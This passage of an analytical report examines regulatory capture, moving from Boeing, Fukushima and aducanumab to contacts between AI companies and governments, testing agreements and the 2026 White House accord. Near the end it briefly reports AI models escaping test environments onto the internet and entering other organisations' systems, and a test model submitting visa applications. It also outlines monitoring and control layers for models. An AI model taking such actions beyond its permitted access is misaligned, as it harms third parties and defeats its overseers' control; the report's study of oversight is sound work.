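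The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing had controlled much of what the FAA knew about MCAS. Committee staff investigated for 18 months, drawing on five hearings, two dozen interviews and about 600,000 pages of records. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting recorded a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and more pilot training. The participants preferred to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

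Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if MAX pilots needed simulator training. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not learn of this and let Boeing leave the system out of the pilots' manual. In an earlier simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly and had judged the result "catastrophic". At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and none of them told the agency.

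In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees were in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors, whose clients chose and paid them. Inside the FAA, specialists wanted more protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, but their managers sided with Boeing.

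The committee's Democratic majority staff blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" and attributed it to regulatory capture. Other inquiries were less critical, at least of delegation. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS and that there were signs Boeing's authorised employees faced undue pressure. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded that the FAA had followed its process and that delegation was basically sound.

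Capture is only one of several explanations in the House inquiry. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment among the main factors. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) mentions both deception by the company and mistakes by the government. A wary regulator can also be deceived, though it is more likely to detect the deception.

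Chance and the airlines also played a part. The evening before the Indonesian crash, a third pilot in the cockpit of the same plane worked out how to cut power to the system, and the crew landed safely. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know.

Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the 737 MAX complied with the regulations. The House staff took this as proof that the regulations were flawed. If the staff are right, a more suspicious FAA engineer applying the same regulations might still have approved the plane.

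A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems. The FAA now approves the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. The law also forbids managers to interfere with those employees, but the manufacturer still pays them.

### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which stood 10 metres above the sea. The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. After interviewing more than 1,100 people, the commission reported in July 2012 that the accident was "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

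The commission's central finding was that TEPCO's staff knew far more than officials at the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, the main regulator, and that this had reversed the relationship between regulator and regulated. The agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Its officials moved around the ministry every few years, and few became experts on reactors.

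In the early 1990s, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a second oversight body, considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electric power, the kind of failure that later destroyed the reactors at Fukushima. It told the utilities that they did not need to, because such an event was unlikely, and then asked them to write the explanation for this.

The parliamentary commission found that the main regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. Executives asked for more research instead of building defences, and the company gave the regulator the figure only on March 7, 2011, four days before the accident. The regulator had meanwhile let TEPCO's deadline for a full review of earthquake and tsunami safety slip by years.

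Much of the contact went through the utilities' trade association, which negotiated with officials over new rules. It wanted to avoid anything that would interrupt the operation of existing plants or help people who were suing to close them. The commission documented the aims of this organised industry lobbying better than it documented any friendships between individuals.

Objecting was risky. In 2000, an inspector who had worked for General Electric told the authorities that TEPCO had concealed cracks in a reactor, and officials passed the inspector's name to TEPCO. Dissent inside the company had little effect. In *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of a ten-year review of the accident, Okuyama (2026) describes how managers put off tsunami defences. He urges companies not to disregard their engineers' technical judgement without good reason when lives are at stake. He also points to TEPCO's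 political and economic influence, which a regulator inside the economy ministry would have found hard to ignore.

In his foreword to the English version, Kurokawa blamed habits he considered Japanese, such as obedience and a reluctance to question authority. Critics replied that this was too easy on the people who made the decisions. The explanation is also weak because Beim found that people in New York also feared contradicting their bosses.

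Several bodies investigated the Fukushima accident. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares four of the reports and shows that the investigators broadly agreed that regulatory oversight had been weak, although TEPCO's own report differed on some points. The investigators had suspected that the other inquiries would be biased, so their agreement is better evidence than any one report.

In 2012 Japan abolished both oversight bodies and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside the economy ministry. The new authority can make old plants meet new standards, and the law restricts staff transfers back to ministries that promote nuclear power. Okuyama thinks TEPCO is still midway through its reform.

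### Aducanumab and the drug regulator

The best-documented close working relationship between a regulator and a company is the one between the FDA and Biogen over aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of the drug after an independent committee found that they were unlikely to succeed. Two years later, the FDA approved it. Staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce reviewed more than 500,000 pages to find out how this had happened, and published their findings in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022).

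In May 2019, Billy Dunn, head of the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, spoke to Biogen's head of research at a conference in Philadelphia. The Biogen executive described findings from the abandoned trials, and Dunn suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting in June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together in a working group.

Over the next 12 months, Biogen and the FDA had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, or more than two a week. The full number is unknown. Biogen kept the records of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the FDA, whose staff did not always file them. At least 66 of the calls and email exchanges had no official record.

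The FDA's statisticians belonged to the working group at first, but they doubted the analyses. In September 2019, one of them told colleagues that the drug did not meet the standard for evidence of effectiveness. Around October, the group stopped inviting them.

In 2020, the FDA's Office of Neuroscience and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document on aducanumab for the agency's outside advisers. The FDA normally writes its own document. It had used joint ones nine times before, all for cancer drugs, and its cancer office said it would have hesitated to use one when reviewers disagreed. The statisticians received the draft at least a month after the writing had begun, and two or three days before their comments were due.

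Biogen could read the FDA's responses to its arguments in advance. The document for the advisers was supposed to help them distinguish the company's arguments from the agency's. On one occasion, however, FDA staff asked Biogen to move an FDA-written paragraph into the company's section, so the advisers read an FDA argument as if it had come from Biogen.

None of the 11 advisers recommended approval in November 2020. In April 2021, a council of the FDA's own experts was also unfavourable. Within about three weeks, the agency switched to accelerated approval, under which a drug can qualify by changing a biological measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The FDA relied on the drug's reduction of amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brain. Dunn had told the advisers in November that the FDA was not using amyloid in this way, and the agency did not consult them again. The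 FDA approved the drug in June 2021, and three advisers resigned in protest.

The FDA reviewed its own conduct in the spring of 2021, after complaints from the consumer group Public Citizen. Its officials interviewed six staff members and found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" but was appropriate because patients had few treatments. They also noted that Dunn had thought one of the trials might be "a home run". The congressional staff replied that the FDA had agreed to the working group before anyone had done the analysis needed to judge this. Both groups of investigators thought the joint document was a mistake.

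The FDA publicly defended frequent contact with companies as part of its job, saying it needs adequate information from them to make decisions (Fortune, 2022). It told ABC News that it had approved the drug based on the scientific evidence (Good Morning America). It also told Congress that it had looked at data from three drugs that reduce amyloid, including some data that had not been available to the advisers.

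Later trials partly supported the FDA's view of amyloid. In September 2022, Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that lecanemab, another drug that reduces amyloid, had slowed patients' decline in a large trial. Two months later, Roche's gantenerumab failed in two trials. Lecanemab's success suggests that amyloid was a more reasonable target than the harshest critics allowed, but it does not show that aducanumab worked.

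The FDA's internal review recommended keeping better records and using joint documents only when the agency's reviewers agree. The FDA was still carrying out these recommendations in August 2022. By then, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had refused to pay for aducanumab outside approved studies. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

### Which cases show rapport

The aducanumab review most closely resembles the bias that Moore and colleagues found in their laboratory advisers, who came to believe in the side they were working for. FDA officials helped build the case for the drug and then judged it. The record contains much clearer evidence of shared work than of friendship, and it does not establish whether the work changed anyone's mind. Dunn was optimistic early on, so his optimism may have led to the close contact, and the statisticians who joined the same group stayed sceptical.

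Some of the senior officials who supported accelerated approval in April 2021 came from outside the Office of Neuroscience, including the head of the FDA's cancer centre. The joint work may have shaped the evidence that reached them, or they may have been persuaded that patients with a fatal disease should have the option. The FDA also proposed a wider use for the drug than the trials had covered. Some Biogen staff were uneasy about this, although the company had "NO plan to push back". An agency that goes further than a company's own staff think wise may be acting out of enthusiasm for a treatment, whether or not its officials are fond of the company.

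A Biogen document described a "high-touch engagement strategy with regulators", the kind of evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss ask for. But a company with confusing data might plan frequent meetings just to explain it. The Boeing minutes are stronger evidence of intent because they record a plan to describe MCAS in a way that would attract less scrutiny.

Of the four cases, the New York Fed provides the strongest evidence of relational, or at least cultural, capture, because its own employees described deference to the banks. But fear of the boss and the need for Goldman's cooperation would explain much of the behaviour. Investigators did not follow any examiner from her first day at a bank to see whether she became more lenient.

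Personal rapport explains much less about the Boeing and Fukushima failures. The people who failed to tell the FAA about the simulator test worked for Boeing, and fear of their employer could have kept them quiet whether or not they liked it. Congress had chosen delegation and funded the FAA accordingly. In Japan, officials lacked expertise and worked for a ministry whose policy was to expand nuclear power. Warmer or cooler relations with TEPCO would not have changed either fact, though a regulator with its own tsunami experts might have asked for the 15.7-metre estimate in 2008.

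In all four cases, the regulator depended on the firm for information. TEPCO and Boeing knew things that their regulators did not, Biogen kept the minutes of its meetings with its regulator, and Goldman could decide how much information to volunteer.

### The relationships nobody investigates

These cases cannot show how often close relationships between regulators and companies go wrong, because governments rarely hold inquiries when there has been no failure. Airlines and pilots, for example, report incidents to aviation authorities in confidence, and this cooperation has attracted far less attention than Boeing's cooperation with its regulator.

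Studying only disasters can mislead investigators. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 regulated firms have a close relationship with their regulator and 200 have a distant one. Suppose also that closeness helps, because officials learn more, so that 1% of the close relationships end in disaster and 2% of the distant ones do. Eight disasters will then occur among the close relationships and four among the distant ones. Investigators who study only those twelve cases will find a close relationship in two thirds of them and may well recommend more distance, which would double the risk.

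Avoiding this mistake requires knowing how often regulators and companies work closely when nothing goes wrong. The congressional staff counted 115 contacts over aducanumab but gave no such count for an ordinary drug. FDA reviewers, who know the work, called the collaboration atypical. Their testimony is useful, but it doesn't compare outcomes. The nine earlier joint documents for cancer drugs are a small start toward a comparison, though nobody has examined those approvals as closely.

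Hindsight also affects how investigators read dissent. In each of these cases, someone objected and lost. Experts disagree about many decisions that turn out well, and an agency that gave way to every objection would approve very little, so a lost objection can look more damning after a disaster than it should. How the objectors were treated is better evidence than the fact that they lost. The FDA's working group stopped inviting the statisticians, and Japanese officials gave an informant's name to the company. Both actions would have been wrong even if the objectors had been mistaken.

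Case studies can still show how a process works. The aducanumab documents show how an agency's doubts can disappear from a briefing paper, which a study of approval rates would not reveal. To learn whether closeness between regulators and firms made such failures more likely, researchers would need records of regulators' contact with every firm, made before anyone knew which decisions would go wrong.

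## Meetings, briefings and staff moves between AI companies and governments

AI regulation is new enough that researchers can still collect records of contact between companies and officials before anyone knows which decisions will go wrong. They have started with interviews, news articles and public comments, which contain much more about lobbying than about personal trust.

### Interviews, news articles and comments

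Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, and agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. A company sets the agenda when it influences which problems officials discuss and what counts as a solution. It might argue that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, or publish its own safety policy before lawmakers have written one. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know them far better than officials do.

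Interviewees also described dinners and private meetings. One thought a particular executive had more influence in policy debates partly because the executive was outgoing and had many relationships. Another said that some elected officials echo executives' views because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". But no interviewee suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry, as Kwak thinks bank regulators did with banks. Regulators had had little time to develop such ties, since no government in the study was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

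The interviewer showed interviewees a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, so they may have mentioned some they would not otherwise have thought of. The sample was also not random, and the only two interviewees listed under government were a current and a former congressional staffer, who would not necessarily know how a safety tester gets on with a developer's engineers.

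Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. They took 25 of the articles from a private forum where researchers had been sharing stories about AI regulation, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The results depended heavily on the source. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum's articles but 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively.

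Two people read each article separately. They picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. A different pair of readers might have produced a different set of labels.

The list of mechanisms is also very broad. It includes hyping a technology and complaining in public about unfair rules, both of which a company can do without changing any regulation. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, none of the 249 instances would count as capture without evidence that policy had moved away from the public interest as a result. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, though they also want policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their list has no entry for friendship or shared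 identity, so the study barely covers relational capture.

Public comments on AI rules are easier to count. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 comments that companies, universities and others had sent to US federal agencies in 40 consultations. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. The companies' comments were not full of the studies and legal references one might expect if companies were burying the agencies in information, as Wagner described.

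Businesses were also no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Of the 38 commenters who made 55% of the self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone give industry control over what regulators know.

A company can make many technical claims about its own systems and cite nothing, because nobody outside the company has studied them. Comments also come after the kind of informal contact that Wagner, Barnes and Peters counted at the EPA. Tran's data would not include private conversations of that kind about AI, and do not show whether the comments changed any official's mind.

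### Meetings and demonstrations

Meeting registers cover some of these conversations. Wei and colleagues cite a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, which found that 77% of the AI meetings registered by senior members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry. In Washington, industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI that year.

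These figures show who meets officials, which matters if repeated contact builds sympathy, but they do not show whether it has done so. A register typically gives the date, the names and a few words about the subject, and it covers ministers and senior officials, not the engineers who test models. A company that had ten tense meetings with an official would also count for more in these figures than one that had a single friendly dinner.

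A register may also not show that a meeting included a demonstration. CNBC reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, demonstrated ChatGPT at a dinner for about 60 members of the House of Representatives in May 2023, the evening before he testified to the Senate. The guests got a meal, a famous speaker and a demonstration together, so, as with the lobbyists' dinners, nobody could tell which of them made an impression. At the hearing, a senator asked whether Altman would be qualified to run a new AI regulator, and Altman turned down the job. Because the dinner was for House members, the senator's question is better evidence of Altman's status than of the dinner's effect.

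Companies had more sustained contact with officials over the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025. The code is voluntary, but following it gives a company a formal way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission says independent experts prepared the code through a process involving nearly 1,000 stakeholders, according to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*. But model developers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, which the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticised as privileged access.

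Birhane and colleagues say that the drafters weakened the code at each stage, until protections for human rights became optional. Capture could explain this, but the drafters may also have learned from developers what was practical. The code sets out how developers should assess and reduce the risks of their models, and developers know best which of the proposed tests they can run. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing successive drafts with what the companies asked for in their workshops, and checking whether the drafters had a technical reason for each change. Meta refused to sign the final code, so at least one large company did not get what it wanted.

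Contact has since continued through a task force of companies that signed the code. The EU AI Office chairs the task force, which is meant to make the code's application consistent. CircleID describes a 2026 study in which Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón argue that large technology companies are becoming "co-stewards" of the rules they have to follow. They worry mainly about the EU's dependence on the companies' expertise and computing infrastructure, which is closer to information capture than to friendship. But the task force also brings officials and company staff together regularly, and the companies' critics have no equivalent seat.

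### Staff moves

People have moved between AI companies and oversight bodies in both directions. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Later that year, Rishi Sunak, who had set up the UK institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft.

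A government institute that hires from AI labs gets people who know how developers train and test their models, and therefore where a test is likely to be weak. These hires may also still have friends at the labs. The prospect of an industry job made patent examiners more lenient but may have made SEC lawyers tougher, so a list of people who moved from labs to the institute is weak evidence of capture. It would be more informative to compare how a lab's former employees judge its models with how their colleagues at the institute judge the same models.

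Some of the best-known moves involve politicians and their staff. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had been known for criticizing the technology industry. After co-founding the French AI company Mistral, O lobbied for a change to the AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. O had a stake in the company, so money is the simplest explanation. But European lobbyists were also appealing to national interests at the time, and O might sincerely have wanted France to have a successful AI company.

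Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to work for Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. This is weak evidence that the move gave Microsoft influence, because the two were its chief executive and its co-founder, Bill Gates, who might well have been invited anyway.

Interviewees said that industry money also funds some positions for technical experts in Congress. A former staffer thought that more technical expertise sometimes made an office less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. The experts may have pointed out real flaws in those proposals, or they may have shared their funders' outlook, and the office would find it hard to tell which.

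Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases of the revolving door in the news articles they studied: six in the United States, three in the UK and one in France. In four of them, officials held a stake in a company while in public office. Selling the shares would remove that conflict of interest but would not affect an official's friendships with former colleagues.

### The cryptography briefings

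In 2026, AI companies told the US government about a danger it might not have discovered itself. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that they and, to a lesser extent, Google had been discussing their progress privately with the administration since the summer. They spoke to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government.

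The public heard about the AI companies' discoveries on December 2, when the NSA called them a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. On the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). Both statements could be true, but even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026).

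In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither company will publish its methods.

Officials may have been able to check the mathematics thoroughly. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid. But the agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA. It is unclear whether British cryptographers checked the result themselves or relied on the Americans.

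Some such results are harder to check than others, depending on the attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained the difference in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), which discusses earlier findings by Anthropic. One was an attack on a digital signature scheme called HAWK, which took a few hours against a weakened version. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Another finding slightly sped up attacks on AES, a widely used cipher. That kind of claim is harder to check, because even when a computer has verified the proof, human experts often need to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

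The NSA has plenty of such experts. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most advanced models and handle an encryption crisis. An NSA cryptographer who can reproduce an attack doesn't need to trust the company that found it, and so is in a much better position than most AI officials.

Reproducing the attack would still not tell her whether the company had disclosed everything its models had found. Having reports from two companies helps a little, because a weakness that one leaves out may appear in the other's. She would also have to judge how soon the weaknesses could become dangerous. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. That estimate depends on how good the unreleased models are, which the companies know the most about. The government also asked the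 companies to pause this research, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

In a different case from the same week, outside cryptographers had much less information. For two weeks, people had been speculating that AI had secretly broken widely used encryption. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. One described a new way for a quantum computer to attack those standards, and the other three supported the security of lattice-based encryption. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that within a day cryptographers could say the attack was no practical threat, because it would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

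They could not do the same for the weaknesses the NSA had warned about, because they had not seen the methods. There is a good reason for secrecy, since publishing an attack before people have changed their systems could help criminals and hostile governments. But it means the public is relying on companies and agencies that agreed on what to say, so their reassurances are not two independent opinions. The FDA's outside advisers had a similar problem with the briefing document the agency wrote with Biogen.

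None of this looks much like regulatory capture, however. The companies volunteered information that led the government to ask them to stop some of their work. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei names no sources for this and approves of the arrangement.

### Which companies want capture

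In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Such critics suspect that companies which talk about safety want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. If complying with a safety law cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of a company's revenue if it made $10 billion a year, but 40% if it made $50 million.

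Critics with different politics share some of this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants the government to regulate AI but not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business does not need to capture the rules because it created them. Carney's argument resembles Stigler's and does not depend on companies winning over officials personally.

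AI safety laws are not always written in a way that would shut out smaller competitors. California's 2025 law, which Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most smaller companies avoid them. Only three of the interviewees in Wei and colleagues' study discussed using regulation to shut out competitors, and one of them said the idea made no sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The revenue threshold does not rule out a different motive, suggested by a former congressional staffer. A large company may support a law that requires what it already does, so that it pays nothing extra while its large competitors have to catch up.

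People who complain of regulatory capture often have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies and investors who make this complaint while opposing rules that would affect them. They also note that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. A company's requests for changes to draft legislation are therefore better evidence of its aims than its chief executive's public statements.

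Others see the contact mainly as a source of expertise that governments lack. The cryptography case supports them, because the NSA could hardly have warned anyone in December about discoveries that the companies had kept to themselves. But companies usually combine their expertise with arguments that serve their interests. The former staffer remembered a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress helpful information mixed with points that suited the exchange. A committee that refused to hear such witnesses because of their bias would also lose the helpful information.

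Relations between Washington and Anthropic have also been too hostile at times to be explained by rapport alone. In early 2026, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. The department's decision suggests that personal rapport had not won over the officials responsible.

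Political leaders and executives can quarrel while their staff stay on friendly terms, though. By December, the same government was coordinating its public statements with Anthropic. Hostility also does not guarantee good oversight, since an official who dislikes a company may dismiss sound evidence, just as one who likes it may accept weak evidence. If personal relations affect decisions, we would expect officials to treat favoured developers more leniently than disfavoured ones whose models pose similar risks. The models that the administration reportedly rejected would be a good test of this, but VandeHei does not name them or their developers.

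## What AI oversight bodies can demand and what they are shown

An official with a legal right to test a model can risk annoying its developer, but one who tests by agreement has to consider whether the developer will hand over the next model. AI oversight bodies differ in whether they have a legal right to test or rely on agreement, and the US government's arrangements with companies vary in the same way.

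| Body or arrangement | Basis | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers' goodwill | Tests of advanced models, often before release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Voluntary agreements | Tests before and after release |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Early access for national security agencies |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary pledge | Auditors who report to the company's board |
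| EU AI Office | EU law | Powers to supervise general-purpose models |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | State law | Reports of serious safety incidents |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | State law | A new oversight office |

Officials with more legal power do not always see more. California can require developers to report serious incidents, but the developer writes the report, and officials receive it after something has gone wrong. The British and American institutes can require very little, yet they may test a model before its public release. Even if a law entitled officials to all of a company's test results, the company could still choose which tests to run.

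### Testing by agreement

The American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind. In May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, it had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A new administration can therefore change the terms even if the risks stay the same.

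The agreements cover evaluations before and after a model's release, along with related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the administration did not disclose their details. The public therefore cannot tell whether the tests are independent evaluations or developer demonstrations, because it does not know who chooses the version that CAISI tests, how long the testers have, whether they can see training records, or whether a developer can delay a report.

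CAISI describes its work as independent. When it announced the new agreements, its director, Chris Fall, said that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding advanced AI, and that working with more companies would help CAISI do more in the public interest. Both claims may be true, but CAISI's independence is hard to check while the terms of the agreements remain private.

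NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. If the public version of a model refuses 98 of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack, a tester sees only two answers and learns little about how much harm the model could do if an attacker got around its refusals. With the safeguards removed, the tester can read all 100 answers. Officials could not easily get such versions without the companies' help, and when a developer keeps a model on its own computers, only the developer can supply one.

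### From access to report

CAISI's published assessment of GLM-5.2 shows what the center can do without such an agreement. The model comes from Z.ai, a Chinese developer that is not among the five companies with agreements. In a 21-page report, CAISI assessed the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, and compared it with earlier leading models from the United States and China. The report lists CAISI's own evaluations separately from the results Z.ai had reported, which helps readers judge how much depends on the developer's own claims. It also describes the benchmarks and the test setup.

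Testers can use a released model as any customer would. For an unreleased model from one of the five American companies, CAISI relies on the developer's goodwill both to get access and to have the safeguards removed. It also has to trust the developer to release the same version it submitted, or to tell CAISI about any changes.

CAISI probably needs the developer least during testing. The tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and a group drawn from several federal agencies runs them, so the testers can use expertise from across the government. Even then, the developer's engineers may know best how to get the strongest performance from the model.

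By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. After the tests, it has to rely on the company again. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the developer to decide whether to fix what the testers find. A developer that likes and respects the testers may act sooner on a private warning, and this benefit of good relations would not appear in a count of published reports.

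### A review that companies can decline

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, which placed requirements on developers, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). In May 2026 the White House was considering an executive order that would have required models to gain approval before release, but the order Trump signed on June 2 set up a voluntary review instead. Companies can give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, with a 30-day window for review. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

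The change from required approval to voluntary review suited the companies, but that does not show that they caused it. In September the vice president openly praised the administration's choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Officials may have adopted that view because of the industry's arguments, or held it before they met anyone from the industry.

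The government may also have more influence than the order's text suggests. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If that is correct, companies have given way without a legal duty to do so. They have reason to, since the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic showed that the government can hurt a company by other means. A testing institute with little formal authority can therefore still have a powerful government behind it. Informal pressure may leave no public record, so outsiders cannot check whether officials press their friends as hard as their critics.

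### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The accord is two pages long, including the signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

It describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator should check it independently. An independent committee of the company's board should receive everyone's reports and make sure problems get fixed.

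Break-ins were a practical concern because Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The accord creates no legal requirements for now, though it says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

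Some participants in the accord had given large sums to support Trump. In 2025, several of the biggest individual gifts to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports him, came from people who run or invest in AI companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, had given $25 million jointly with his wife. The donations are a reason to suspect materialist capture, but they do not show that the money influenced the accord.

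Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the same text, despite poor relations with Trump's supporters and a record of arguing for slower development. He told reporters it was only "a start". Since the accord has the same terms for every company and poses no threat to any of them, it is a poor test of whether the administration favours its friends.

### Reporting to the task force

The administration assigned the follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day window to settle how the government should handle AI. The window closes around February 12, 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and helps run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build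 a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and ways around their safeguards.

The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told companies that week that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. But the White House said the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. Under such a system, officials also learn only about incidents that a company has noticed and decided to report. If companies expect a public scolding for reporting incidents, the less scrupulous ones may not look as hard for them.

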